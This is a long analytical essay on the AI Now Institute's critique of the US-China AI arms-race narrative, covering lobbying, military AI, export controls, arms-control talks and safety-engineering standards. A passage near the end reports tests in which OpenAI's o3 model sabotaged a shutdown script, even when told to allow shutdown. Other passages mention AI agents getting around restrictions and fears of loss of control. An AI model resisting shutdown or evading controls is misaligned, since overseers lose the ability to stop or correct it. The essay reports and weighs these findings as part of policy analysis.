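# The AI Now Institute's critique of military AI and the AI arms-race narrative

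## Who the critics are and what they argue

The AI Now Institute is a research and advocacy organisation in New York that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence and the power of the companies that build it. Its researchers are among the most persistent critics of the arms-race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are in a contest over AI that one side must win. Politicians and executives use this claim to justify policies, particularly AI industrial policy, which is state support for a national AI industry through subsidies, procurement, infrastructure and export controls. Most of the dispute concerns foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The best known are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

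### The institute and its researchers

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded AI Now at New York University in 2017, when Crawford worked at Microsoft Research and Whittaker at Google. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* describes a centre meant to study the spread of machine learning into fields like healthcare and law. AI Now has operated independently since mid-2022. It accepts no corporate funding, and its money comes mostly from foundations. InfluenceWatch, a website where a conservative research group profiles its political opponents, lists the Omidyar Network, the Open Society Foundations and the Ford Foundation among the donors.

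The institute both publishes and campaigns. In 2023 it joined two other non-profits in proposing "Zero Trust AI Governance". The proposal urged the government to apply existing consumer-protection and anti-discrimination law to AI rather than rely on companies' promises, according to PYMNTS's *AI Policy Group Says Promising Self-Regulation Is Same Thing as No Regulation*. The institute's staff testify before Congress and city councils. In October 2026 it co-hosted a "People's AI Assembly" in New York, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani called for public officials to hold AI companies accountable, according to the institute's *Press* page.

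Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, a lawyer, are the institute's co-executive directors, and Kate Brennan is its senior director. All three work mainly on market power and regulation. Whittaker helped organise the 2018 employee walkouts at Google and is now president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messaging service Signal. She wrote "Mind the Gap", a paper on the military use of foundation models, with West and Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist.

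Khlaaf came to the subject from safety engineering for nuclear, defence and aviation systems, and worked at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021. In those industries, a developer normally has to show that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use before anyone relies on it. In much of its technical argument, including "Safety Co-Option", which Khlaaf wrote with West, the institute asks why AI companies should face a lighter burden.

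### Four claims

The critics' case contains four claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others:

1. The arms-race narrative is poorly supported.
2. It brings AI companies money and shields them from regulation.
3. It lets untested AI into military and other critical systems.
4. It displaces rules made by accountable public bodies.

Only the first claim is about whether the narrative is true. The second is about who benefits from it, and a company can profit from the narrative just as easily whether it is true or false. A further question is how capable or reliable AI is, which bears on the first and third claims in different ways. The critics often answer all these questions together.

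Their case against the truth of the narrative begins with the race's goal, which is often said to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *AI's False Gods* (2025), the opening chapter of the AI Now Institute's report "Artificial Power", points out that nobody has settled what would count as AGI. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits. The chapter also cites a survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

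That survey is weak support today. The respondents had not seen the models of 2026, and they were answering a question about technology, whereas two states can race over AI that falls well short of AGI. The critics' case would be stronger if there were signs that a lead does not last, or that Chinese leaders are pursuing a different goal from the one Washington has in mind. Evidence that a lead of some months brings a durable military or economic advantage would greatly weaken their case. The chapter's own example of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model matched leading American ones with far fewer resources, suggests both that a lead is hard to keep and that the competition is real.

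The claim about money and regulation is easier to check, because lobbying leaves records. The chapter lists a federal data-protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill, whose opponents all invoked the race with China. Fully supporting the claim would take evidence that companies made the argument, legislators repeated it, and the bill failed for that reason. Policies that hurt the industry in the name of the race would count against the claim. The chapter acknowledges one such policy, the export controls that closed a large market to the chipmaker Nvidia, which was "deeply unhappy" about them. The race narrative therefore benefits some companies more than others.

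One reply accepts the benefit but denies that it explains very much. According to The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, a company that wanted to stop could not, since its employees would defect to competitors, its valuation would collapse, its investors would sue, and China would carry on regardless. On this view, the executives are caught in a race they did not invent as a marketing device. This is a good argument about competition between American companies, but the claim about China assumes what Chinese developers would do, which is part of what the critics dispute.

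The military claim needs a different kind of evidence. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions to spare civilians. An AI system that misidentifies people or invents information can therefore contribute to unlawful killing, even if it scores well on general tests. The AI Now Institute stresses that large language models make errors in such settings, and that an adversary who compromised one could influence military decisions. Records of systems fielded without tests for their intended task, especially where officials gave speed as the reason, would support the claim. Results showing that a system did at least as well in actual use as the procedure it replaced would undermine it. Armed forces publish few such results but may have run tests they have not disclosed, so critics can often show only that a system has not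 been publicly shown to be reliable, not that it is untested.

The argument that AI companies are displacing public rules gained two new examples in autumn 2026. eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that the largest AI companies were working on their own standards body. In October, Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill on the safety of the most advanced models. Merchant's *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026) called the bill "remarkably self-serving". It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

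Merchant is AI Now's journalist in residence, so he is restating the institute's case, not supporting it independently. The draft is awkward for both sides. It would give a public authority binding power over private companies, as the critics want, but a company wrote it and set the threshold so high that most of the failures AI Now complains about would fall below it. The draft also borrows language from SB 53, an AI safety law. California passed that law in 2025, which is evidence that legislatures can still act. To support the strong form of their claim, the critics must show that the arms-race narrative pushed public rules aside, and that ordinary lobbying or a divided Congress would not have done so anyway.

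The critics' proposals are fairly conventional. In Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), Kak argued that fines and lawsuits come after the harm, and asked for "rules of the road" that cover the companies' business model. According to a summary in the AI Now Institute's list of press coverage, Khlaaf argued in a September 2026 opinion article in *Nature* that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as aviation and banking do.

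### The companies' turn to military work

The third claim would have applied to little in 2018, when much of Silicon Valley kept its distance from the armed forces. Google employees protested that year against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage, and the company responded by ruling out the use of its AI in weapons. The AI Now Institute traces the industry's later reversal through a few decisions.

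| Date | Company | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google | Bars the use of its AI for weapons after the Maven protests |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Changes its usage policy so that militaries may use its tools |
| November 2024 | Meta | Makes its Llama models available to the US government for national-security use |
| February 2025 | Google | Drops its pledge and allows AI for weapons and surveillance, over employees' protests |

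The institute links the later decisions to the Biden administration's 2024 move to treat AI as a national security matter. The companies' policy arguments also shifted toward national security. OpenAI told the government that a broad right to train models on copyrighted material was a security imperative. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that authoritarian governments might gain military dominance through AI, and cited this as a reason to speed up American leadership.

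Companies changed their usage policies while the arms-race narrative was becoming more influential in Washington, but the timing does not establish why. Executives may have come to believe the narrative, wanted the contracts, or both. The policy changes also do not establish that anyone then deployed a model without testing it.

### The quarrel with existential-risk researchers

Many people who study existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe, share AI Now's distrust of the AI race. They fear a loss of control, in which a system more capable than its makers pursues aims the makers did not intend and can no longer stop. They consider a race dangerous because it leaves too little time to solve that problem.

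Jacob Coxon put this view bluntly when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement, in which he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Days later Amodei called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing the most advanced work.

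AI Now's researchers think that warnings of this kind help to drive the race. *AI's False Gods* argues that warning of extinction makes AI seem immensely powerful, although in the researchers' view present systems are deeply flawed. This supports the argument that the United States must keep AI from China, which leads to export controls and support for American companies. The publicity also attracts users and investors. Policy debate narrows to whether development should go faster or slower, and leaves out discrimination, faulty systems and corporate power. The chapter cites the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, where existential risk dominated the agenda and Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, argued in a speech on the sidelines that existing harms deserved action too.

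Others outside the institute have reached similar conclusions. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compared the AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who held off regulation by calling for more research. He argued that the AI industry gets the same result by filling the debate with possible future dangers. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru spoke of "regulatory capture" in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). West had described one form of it years earlier in AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*, observing that OpenAI tended to ask for regulation of AGI, or of models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling. Anthropic's 2026 draft bill, with its billion-dollar trigger, fits that description rather well.

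The institute kept its position after the alarm of September 2026. According to its press list, Kak told *The Guardian* that doomsday warnings let companies pose as the only ones able to solve problems they created, while West said that executives issued such warnings and cut spending on basic security. Boyan Milanov, a senior research scientist at the institute, told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that AI "doomerism" had no scientific work behind it. In *WIRED* on 10 November, Khlaaf distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims", in the press list's wording, and on 1 December she discussed the reliability of AI in warfare on BBC News.

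The charge poorly explains the motives of some of the people it targets. Coxon gave up his job. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, and who remained committed to their warnings after policymakers had largely stopped listening. They include the prize-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, neither of whom needs to sell a chatbot. AI Now can answer that it is talking about effects, and that a sincere warning may still help the industry.

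But the effects are also mixed, and some of the evidence comes from Kak. In the same week of September, she told *The Guardian* that the burst of news about AI safety had opened a "really important policy opportunity". If she was right, fear of catastrophe had made regulation more likely, at least for a time. Futrelle (2026) drew that conclusion in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in *The Nation*, a magazine of the American left, and argued for taking the danger seriously and therefore regulating aggressively.

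The deeper disagreement is about evidence. Khlaaf told CNN that scientific claims must be falsifiable, or they come to resemble religious arguments. Nobody can observe an extinction in advance, but engineers in her former field estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened by breaking them down into component failures they can measure. Researchers who fear a loss of control could meet her demand in the same way, for instance by testing whether AI agents get around their restrictions.

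The two camps interpret the same incidents differently. After the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Khlaaf said that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the intrusion well before it reached the company's data. Milanov likewise blamed the rogue behaviour of AI agents on companies that had neglected standard protections. People worried about control see an agent breaking through weak security as a warning that a stronger agent will break through better security. Khlaaf's interpretation will be more convincing if competent, conventional security continues to contain agents as they improve, but very hard to sustain if agents begin to defeat safeguards that her own profession would have approved.

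## How the race argument works in US policy and international talks

Large technology companies were citing China as a reason not to regulate them well before ChatGPT appeared. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included the reply "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case anyone proposed breaking up Facebook. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) collects statements of this kind and provides much of the evidence for the first half of the history that Brennan, Kak and West gave two years later in "Artificial Power". Companies initially used the race to argue against regulation. In the second period, which the three call "AI arms race 2.0", companies and officials also used it to justify public support for the industry.

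### The race as a defence against regulation

The evidence is uneven for the critics' three examples: the privacy law, the antitrust bills and the AI accountability bill. On privacy, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, warned that the proposed law could hold American companies back in a "global race with China". This argument was weak because it depended on Chinese companies being free to use personal data as they pleased. China had been adding data-protection rules for years, as the AI Now Institute pointed out, and Chinese citizens were objecting to facial recognition in housing estates. The argument may not have been effective either, since the privacy bill stalled largely because it would have overridden California's privacy law.

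On AI accountability, the 2023 essay offers little more than the views of one think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which preferred "non-regulatory approaches to governance" and was chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The debate over the antitrust bills is much better documented.

### One bill, from lobbying to defeat

The most prominent of them, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products over those of rivals that depend on the platforms. It grew out of an 18-month investigation in the House of Representatives, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 16 votes to 6.

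The national security case against the bill began in September 2021, when a trade association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that the House antitrust bills would restrict mergers by American companies but not by their foreign rivals. That month, twelve former security officials, including former defence secretary Leon Panetta, asked Congress to pause and consider the effect on competition with China, according to Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021). The American Economic Liberties Project (2021), which campaigns against monopolies, replied that the signatories had financial and other ties to the companies. Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to the industry or funded by it.

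A second letter followed in April 2022. The former homeland security secretary Jeh Johnson helped draft it, and his law firm, Paul, Weiss (2022), summarised it as a warning about disinformation and cyberattacks by foreign adversaries. Distrust of these letters came from the right as well as the left. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Big Tech’s National Security Red Herring* described them as part of a lobbying campaign to move the debate away from the substance of the reforms.

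The companies and their allies certainly made the argument, but it is harder to say whether it decided the outcome. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *How big tech defeated the biggest antitrust push in decades* (2022), draws on 45 interviews and describes a campaign that used different arguments for each party. For Democrats, the argument was that the bills would hurt marginalised groups and privacy, and for Republicans, that they threatened free speech and free markets. The article also mentions China. Chris Coons, a Democratic senator close to President Biden, said he sympathised with the concern about competitiveness.

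The blow that the paper calls deadly came instead from a dispute over content moderation. In spring 2022 a group of internet-law academics, some of whom had received Google funding, argued that the bill could prevent platforms from removing hate speech and misinformation. Four Democratic senators then pressed its sponsor, Amy Klobuchar, for changes. She would lose the Democrats if she refused, but agreeing would lose her Republicans who thought that the platforms already removed too much conservative speech.

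Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, never called a vote on the bill. He told donors in July that it lacked support, according to *Big tech spent $95 million trying to kill Congress’ most aggressive oversight* (Edgerton and Birnbaum, 2022). Writing in *The American Prospect*, a left-leaning magazine, Dayen (2023) holds Schumer responsible and reports that he never privately counted the votes. Dayen's long account of the defeat describes $277 million of industry lobbying but does not mention China. The industry's own campaign group, Don’t Break What Works (2022), listed national security first among its reasons for the bill's failure, ahead of privacy, content moderation and inflation, but the group had reason to prefer that explanation to one about money.

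The race argument was therefore one of several arguments against the bill, which would very likely have failed even without it. As the critics say, companies plainly used the race argument to oppose regulation. It gave at least one influential senator a respectable reason to hesitate. It may also have given others cover for a decision they had made because of donors or hostile advertising, though interviews rarely reveal such motives.

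The argument has also failed. In 2025 Republican leaders sought a moratorium on state AI regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the measure as the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. Supporters made the race central to their case. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, told StateScoop that America could not win while it "shackle[d]" its companies with conflicting state rules. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort, named China among those who "hated the moratorium", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, and then voted to remove it.

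By 2026 the proposal had returned in a different form. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reports that a September draft from Senate negotiators would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Both are drafts, and the companies would still gain a great deal from a single national law. Even so, legislators would hardly have written the Senate draft if they believed that any federal restraint would hand victory to China.

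Opponents of regulation can also make their case without invoking China. "Artificial Power" itself describes how eight Democratic members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest models. In their letter, they expressed concern about the "innovation economy of California". The governor vetoed the bill.

### From deregulation to industrial policy

The AI Now Institute dates the second period from President Biden's executive order on AI, his 2024 national security memorandum and his controls on chip exports. These measures committed the government to using AI widely, helped the industry build data centres, and were meant to deny China the most advanced chips. The support came with some conditions. President Trump repealed the executive order, dropped the conditions, and declared it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".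 His budget office wrote rules to speed up government purchases of AI. The Department of Energy identified sixteen federal sites for data centres, and an order to expand coal mining cited the electricity the data centres would need.

In July 2025 the administration published an AI plan entitled "Winning the Race". In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an essay urging a harder line on Beijing, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) complain that the plan mentions China only twice. This suggests that officials could by then use the word "race" to justify support for the industry while saying very little about China.

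The National AI Research Resource shows how the race argument can change a policy's purpose. Its designers wanted to give researchers around the country access to computing power and so loosen the largest companies' hold on AI. The institute warned in 2023 that it would end up renting its computers from those same companies. Biden's 2024 memorandum then recast the program as a project for national competitiveness.

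Model developers gain from these policies through government contracts, easier permits and limits on rivals' access to chips. Chipmakers lose customers because of those limits, which is why the institute calls the race a "double-edged sword". Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion in early 2025 after the US government began requiring licences to export a chip the company had designed for China.

Chipmakers got their way in May 2025, when the Commerce Department withdrew Biden's "diffusion rule", which would have limited chip sales to much of the world. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The government later tightened controls again. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting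 GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule is meant to close a gap in the earlier controls, which let Chinese developers rent abroad the chips they could not import.

Nvidia still appeals to nationalism by promoting "sovereign AI", the idea that every country should be able to produce its own AI. Every country that agrees is a potential customer. The European Commission has announced €20 billion for "gigafactories" meant to house 100,000 AI chips each.

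The US government keeps writing rules that the most important chip company opposes, which it would not do if it merely served the AI industry. Many officials probably believe the race is real. This weakens the suggestion that the narrative is only a commercial device, though the officials could be wrong.

### What AI has done since 2025

"Artificial Power" combined its account of who benefits with strong doubts about the technology. It cited researchers' doubts about scaling and reported that 84 per cent thought the underlying neural networks were insufficient to achieve AGI. It also criticised the "shallowness of today's AI models" and dismissed hard mathematics tests as measuring a narrow ability to answer closed-ended questions.

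That description is out of date. AI models have since reportedly completed two tasks whose answers nobody knew in advance. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model called Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including one that was 27 years old, in every major operating system and browser. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, until then a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The proof of the main result is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

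None of this strictly refutes the survey of researchers, because developers have changed their methods as well as their scale. But the survey is no longer a good reason to treat advanced AI as mainly marketing.

Giving up this premise would weaken the critics' case less than one might expect. Their points about lobbying, the abandoned conditions on public support, and the cost to the public of data centres that may not be profitable would still stand. A model that can find flaws in every browser strengthens the case for independent oversight. But it also gives states a better reason to compete, so the critics could no longer imply that the race has no real prize.

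But capability alone does not show that one side must win. Dodge and Hochberg believe DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models. If they are right, American companies' spending on their models also helps their competitors progress, and a lead is worth less than the race narrative implies.

### How race talk could crowd out agreements

The critics also claim that the race narrative displaces public rules, and this claim extends beyond Washington. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race can do damage even where no race yet exists. In their account, a government that thinks its rival is racing expects the rival to cheat on any agreement and sees its own caution as falling behind, so it speeds up. The rival sees this and does the same, which leaves both with less time for safety. In *The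 Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese state drive for superintelligence of the kind American advocates described, and that acting on the story could bring one about.

The claim that race talk leads states to refuse treaties is plausible but very hard to test, because a state responding to a real rivalry would behave the same way.

The February 2025 AI summit in Paris fits the mechanism best. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told delegates he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not safety. According to the AI Now Institute, the administration's message there and at similar events was that foreign regulation is an economic attack on American companies. China signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain declined to. France, the host, was also in the race, and President Macron announced about €110 billion in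 investment pledges. The declaration was not binding, so rejecting it had little effect on actual rules.

International support for joint statements on responsible military AI has declined. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first summit on the subject, in The Hague in 2023. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

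The race argument fits the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, less well. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Midway through the review conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate one (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

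Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate". The parties settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. Løvold (2026) also blames the United States in his headline, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, but his account of the final hours focuses on Russia's refusal.

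The idea of an AI race between America and China explains little of this deadlock. Under a consensus rule, one determined state can block an agreement, and Russia would have reasons to object even without any talk of an AI race. Most governments still wanted binding rules after years of hearing the race argument. They could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s, though perhaps without the states whose weapons worry them most.

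Direct talks between the United States and China have produced at least one narrow agreement on AI, reached in November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up anything it wanted, and neither can check the other's compliance. It still shows that the two governments can agree on AI when avoiding an accident matters more to both of them than gaining an advantage.

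### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg think such agreements are a trap. They argue that China is behind in foundation models and the hardware that runs them, so any general slowdown would help it catch up. They expect that American courts would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. They regard China's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as an attempt to write the rules in China's favor. As historical examples, they cite Germany's rearmament in breach of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance with agreements.

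Advocates of the race argument are most persuasive on verification. An inspector can count missiles, but an AI model looks the same whether it is drafting a legal brief or a fraudulent email. They conclude that the United States should develop AI as fast as possible and deny China chips, manufacturing tools, software and access to cloud computing.

The export controls that Dodge and Hochberg favour depend on much of the information they say nobody can get. To keep chips from China, American officials must know where the chips are and who is using them, including in data centres abroad. If officials can learn this despite smugglers' efforts to hide it, inspectors could learn at least as much with a host government's consent. Dodge and Hochberg cite leaks in the present controls as proof that a treaty would fail, including a 2025 fraud case in Singapore over servers containing restricted Nvidia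 chips. But those leaks are also evidence against export controls. A treaty could limit the size of training runs, which need large sites and a lot of electricity, without covering every use of a model, though such a limit would be a much weaker check on small or secret projects.

The essay also contains evidence that weighs against its conclusion, in a section that the two authors say Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote. In tests by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still did so in 7. These were contrived tests of a model that is now old. But if such behaviour persists in stronger systems, it endangers China as much as the United States, and arms control between enemies usually starts from a shared danger.

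### Would state control make limits easier?

Some people want to put the most advanced AI under direct government control. In November 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. That proposal is a clear example of the race narrative, but people can also defend state control as a way to end a race. A government can halt its own project by order, whereas to restrain private companies it must pass laws and enforce them. Foreign inspectors would have only a few official sites to visit, and the officials in charge would have no investors to satisfy.

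History gives this argument only limited support. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then ran a vast secret programme, much of it through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The state fully controlled the work, which made the deception easier because the convention provided for no inspections.

Judging by their other positions, the AI Now researchers would probably object to the secrecy of such a project but not to public ownership itself. In 2023 the institute criticised the government for planning to rent computing power when it could build its own. In a statement on the institute's website, Khlaaf says that the race already serves to "avert safety and security scrutiny within military applications", and a classified project would extend that exemption to the most powerful systems. The same few companies would probably supply the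 chips and the engineers.

The institute can cite its own precedent, the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the programme, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI, and it missed its goals. Today's technology is far stronger, so a new project might well succeed, which would make oversight more pressing. A state project could admit foreign inspectors and report openly to an elected legislature, but a government that had built it to defeat China would have little reason to accept either.

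## Who decides how safe is safe enough

A government that took over the most advanced AI would still have to decide how much harm to accept for the benefits. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and the research groups close to them have been making this decision for the public. In their view, the companies use the race with China to justify safety standards far below those of other dangerous industries.

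### The nuclear precedent

They follow Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial reactors, and who pioneered ways of quantifying technological risk. Starr held that experts should estimate how likely an accident is and how many people it would harm, while the public, through its representatives, should decide how much of that risk to bear. This risk tolerance determines the risk threshold, above which someone must act and below which society may accept the risk. He thought that letting technical experts make the public's decision as well was a sign of autocracy.

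The public also has to decide how to add up harm. Suppose one accident disables a single person for a year and another disables 365 people for a day each. The two are equally bad if only the total number of days matters. Under what Starr called an individual value system, the first is worse, because each additional day harms a person more than the one before. He believed that autocracies and armed forces gave too much weight to the welfare of the whole, and that democracies used a mixture. Engineers now make a slightly different distinction between individual risk, which is one person's yearly chance of death, and societal risk, which is the chance of an accident that kills many people.

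Khlaaf and Myers West think the US government is moving towards the autocratic scale as it adopts military AI. They infer this from the general direction of policy. They cannot cite a lowered numerical safety threshold because nobody had set one for AI.

In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Starr (1981) proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year among a million people, which he considered similar to the routine risks of everyday life. His design target was 10⁻⁸, which the abstract equates with 0.1 deaths a year per million, but 10⁻⁸ is actually 0.01 deaths per million. Khlaaf and Myers West copied the mismatch into a footnote. It also appears in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors.

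That history makes Starr an odd authority for the view that industry should not set its own safety levels. His proposal relied heavily on the industry's financial interest in protecting its plants, and the regulator would require protections that this interest did not secure, such as containment buildings. American regulators had also approved reactors for about two decades without directly asking how safe was safe enough, and they had no method for calculating a plant's overall risk until 1975.

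The NRC developed its own goals through a more public process. Its advisory committee called for them in 1979, soon after the accident at Three Mile Island. The agency held two workshops with industry, public-interest groups and academics, published a draft for comment in 1982, and issued a trial version in 1983 and a final policy in 1986. Under the trial version, reactor accidents were to add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of sudden accidental death for an average person living within a mile of a plant.

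Khlaaf and Myers West describe the American tradition as one of broad democratic deliberation. That is generous, since appointed commissioners made the decision and industry bodies submitted their own proposals. But outsiders could see and dispute the number the commissioners chose. The trigger in Anthropic's draft bill specifies the size of a disaster but gives no figure for its likelihood.

### From a threshold to a requirement

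Engineers turn a threshold into a requirement for a particular piece of equipment. One common scheme uses safety integrity levels, which grade a protective system by how often it fails when needed. Suppose a valve must shut off a gas line whenever the pressure rises too high, and the pressure rises too high 1,000 times.

| Level | Chance of failure each time | Expected failures in 1,000 demands |
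|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 to 10 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.1 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.01 to 0.1 |

If the pressure surges once a year, and every surge would cause an explosion without the valve, a public that tolerates one explosion in 5,000 years needs a valve that fails at most 0.02 per cent of the time, which is level 3. Each level is ten times stricter than the one below it, so the error in Starr's target changes the required level by one.

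The same table does not suit a language model, so 95 per cent accuracy should not be read as level 1. The table works for the valve because the valve has a single job, and everyone agrees on what counts as a demand and what counts as a failure. A model's accuracy is its share of correct answers to a chosen set of questions, and other questions would give another figure. Many wrong answers are harmless, but a few could kill. Errors also cluster. A model that misreads a dialect will do so repeatedly, and a second copy used as a check will probably make the same mistake. Safety also depends on the rest of the system, so a mediocre model whose work is checked by a competent person may be safer than a very accurate one that controls the valve directly.

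Someone would therefore have to define the task, the setting and what counts as failure for each use of a model. Khlaaf and Myers West want this, and they compare it to aviation, where regulators certify each aircraft design against specific requirements.

### New meanings for old words

AI companies, on the two authors' account, measure something else and borrow the engineers' vocabulary for it. They call this "safety revisionism".

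In engineering, safety means freedom from intolerable risk, including the risk from a system that works as intended. AI developers often use the word to mean that a model pursues the goals people want it to (alignment) or that it lacks dangerous abilities. They test for such abilities with capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do in general. A model could pass these tests and still be too unreliable to run a water plant.

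The authors believe the new meaning has made safety easier to dismiss. In his Paris speech, Vance said the AI future would be won by building things such as "reliable power plants" and not by "hand-wringing about safety", but power plants are reliable largely because of safety engineering.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Regulators often require one before approving a system. The threshold comes first, and the case has to show that the system meets it. The version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework that the authors quote instead described "a robustness target set based on a safety case", which reverses the order and lets the developer choose the target it will later claim to have met. Anthropic's framework called for an "affirmative case" that its models would not autonomously try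 to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. The authors object that Anthropic gave no probabilities and left terms like "catastrophe" undefined.

Both companies have since revised their frameworks on their own authority, which a reactor operator could not do with its licence. In *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a Democracy Now! interview from August 2026, Amy Goodman mentioned Anthropic's announcement that it was dropping its core safety promise, and Khlaaf answered that AI companies were "reinventing safety".

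The meaning of "red-teaming" has also changed. In computer security, a red team stages an attack on an organisation to test whether it can detect the attack and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a model until it produces harmful output, then training it to refuse. The nearest equivalent in engineering is a stress test, which can reveal faults but cannot show that few remain.

Khlaaf and Myers West fear that military buyers will see established safety terms and assume that the checks those terms normally imply have been done. The Pentagon's own safety standard, MIL-STD-882, defines acceptable risk. Yet Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to work out how to evaluate foundation models, relied on capability evaluations and was replaced by a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". This is good evidence that officials set aside methods they already had. However, Khlaaf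 and Myers West do not identify an official who approved a system because its developer had misused the term "safety case".

The Pentagon also openly declared in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. This is a very clear example of what the critics describe, the race lowering the threshold for safety. But a government department made that decision, while Khlaaf and Myers West mainly blame the technologists.

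### Nuclear rules and the demand for power

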